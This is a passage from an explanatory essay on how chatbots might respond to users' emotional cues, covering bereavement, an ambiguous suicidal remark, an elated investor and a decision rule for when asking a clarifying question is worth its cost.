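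The bereaved user has mentioned a death but not how they feel about it. They may be devastated, relieved or too busy to feel much. OpenAI tells its models not to pretend to know what a user is going through. A short condolence is appropriate in any of these cases. Adding a paragraph about therapy would be the kind of reflex Askell and colleagues want to avoid.

When a system stores information about a user, it helps to separate what the user has stated from what the system has inferred, as Monteiro and colleagues do. A chatbot that has stored the fact that a user's mother died can avoid suggesting a Mother's Day gift. The entry "user is grieving" is a guess that becomes less reliable over time.

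People disagree more about the cover-letter message. The user could be tired of applying for jobs, or could be thinking about suicide. Replying with a list of helplines may make a weary applicant feel unheard, while ignoring the sentence could mean missing a crisis. Asking what the user means should be acceptable to most people on either side, because it lets the user decide how much to disclose. The chatbot should still shorten the letter, since refusing would penalise the user for being open. Kirk and colleagues' concern for human bonds is a reason to also ask whether the user has talked to anyone about this. Alerting a relative because of one ambiguous sentence would be hard to defend.

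Putting all one's savings into a single stock is risky whatever the investor's mood, so the model should give the elated investor the same warning it would give a calm one. When a user asks whether to buy a particular stock, OpenAI's approved reply gives no direct recommendation but mentions that index funds suit most people better. The investor's elation is a further reason to suggest waiting until tomorrow. After that, respect for autonomy favours answering the question about brokers, which the user could look up in a minute anyway. Matching the user's excitement was right for the future law student, but here it would encourage a decision that may be hard to undo.

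If the investor adds that they haven't slept for two nights, the case for holding back the answer is stronger. OpenAI described a similar user, who felt invincible after two sleepless nights and believed they could drive around the clock. It wanted ChatGPT to explain the danger and recommend rest before any action.

None of these positions justifies changing the facts in an answer because of a user's mood, or letting advertisers exploit that mood. They differ mainly on how strongly a model should act on hints of emotion, how long it should remember them, and when it should override a request.

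### Asking instead of assuming

It is worth asking the user when the question costs less than the mistake it is likely to prevent. Let $p$ be the probability that a worrying interpretation is right, $L$ the harm of missing it and $q$ the cost of asking. If the user answers truthfully, asking is better than assuming that all is well when

$$pL > q$$

Suppose asking a question does one unit of harm, by annoying the user, and missing a crisis does 1,000. Asking is then worthwhile whenever the probability of a crisis is above 0.1%, so the chatbot should ask about the cover-letter message even if it is probably harmless. If treating a frustrated user as calm does only half a unit of harm, asking about frustration isn't worthwhile even when the user is certainly frustrated. The chatbot should instead ask the user with the deadline which error message they see.

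These estimates of harm are invented, and the real harms change with use. Each unnecessary question about suicide makes the next one more annoying. People also don't always answer truthfully, so "I'm fine" makes a crisis less likely but doesn't rule it out. If a user writes that they plan to kill themselves tonight, the chatbot should offer help immediately instead of first asking what they meant.

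Asking what would help is useful even if the model has misjudged how the user feels, because the user can answer without accepting any label for their emotion. For example, when a user mentions feeling a little lonely, OpenAI's approved reply offers to talk about it or about something else, then asks, "What would help you most right now?"
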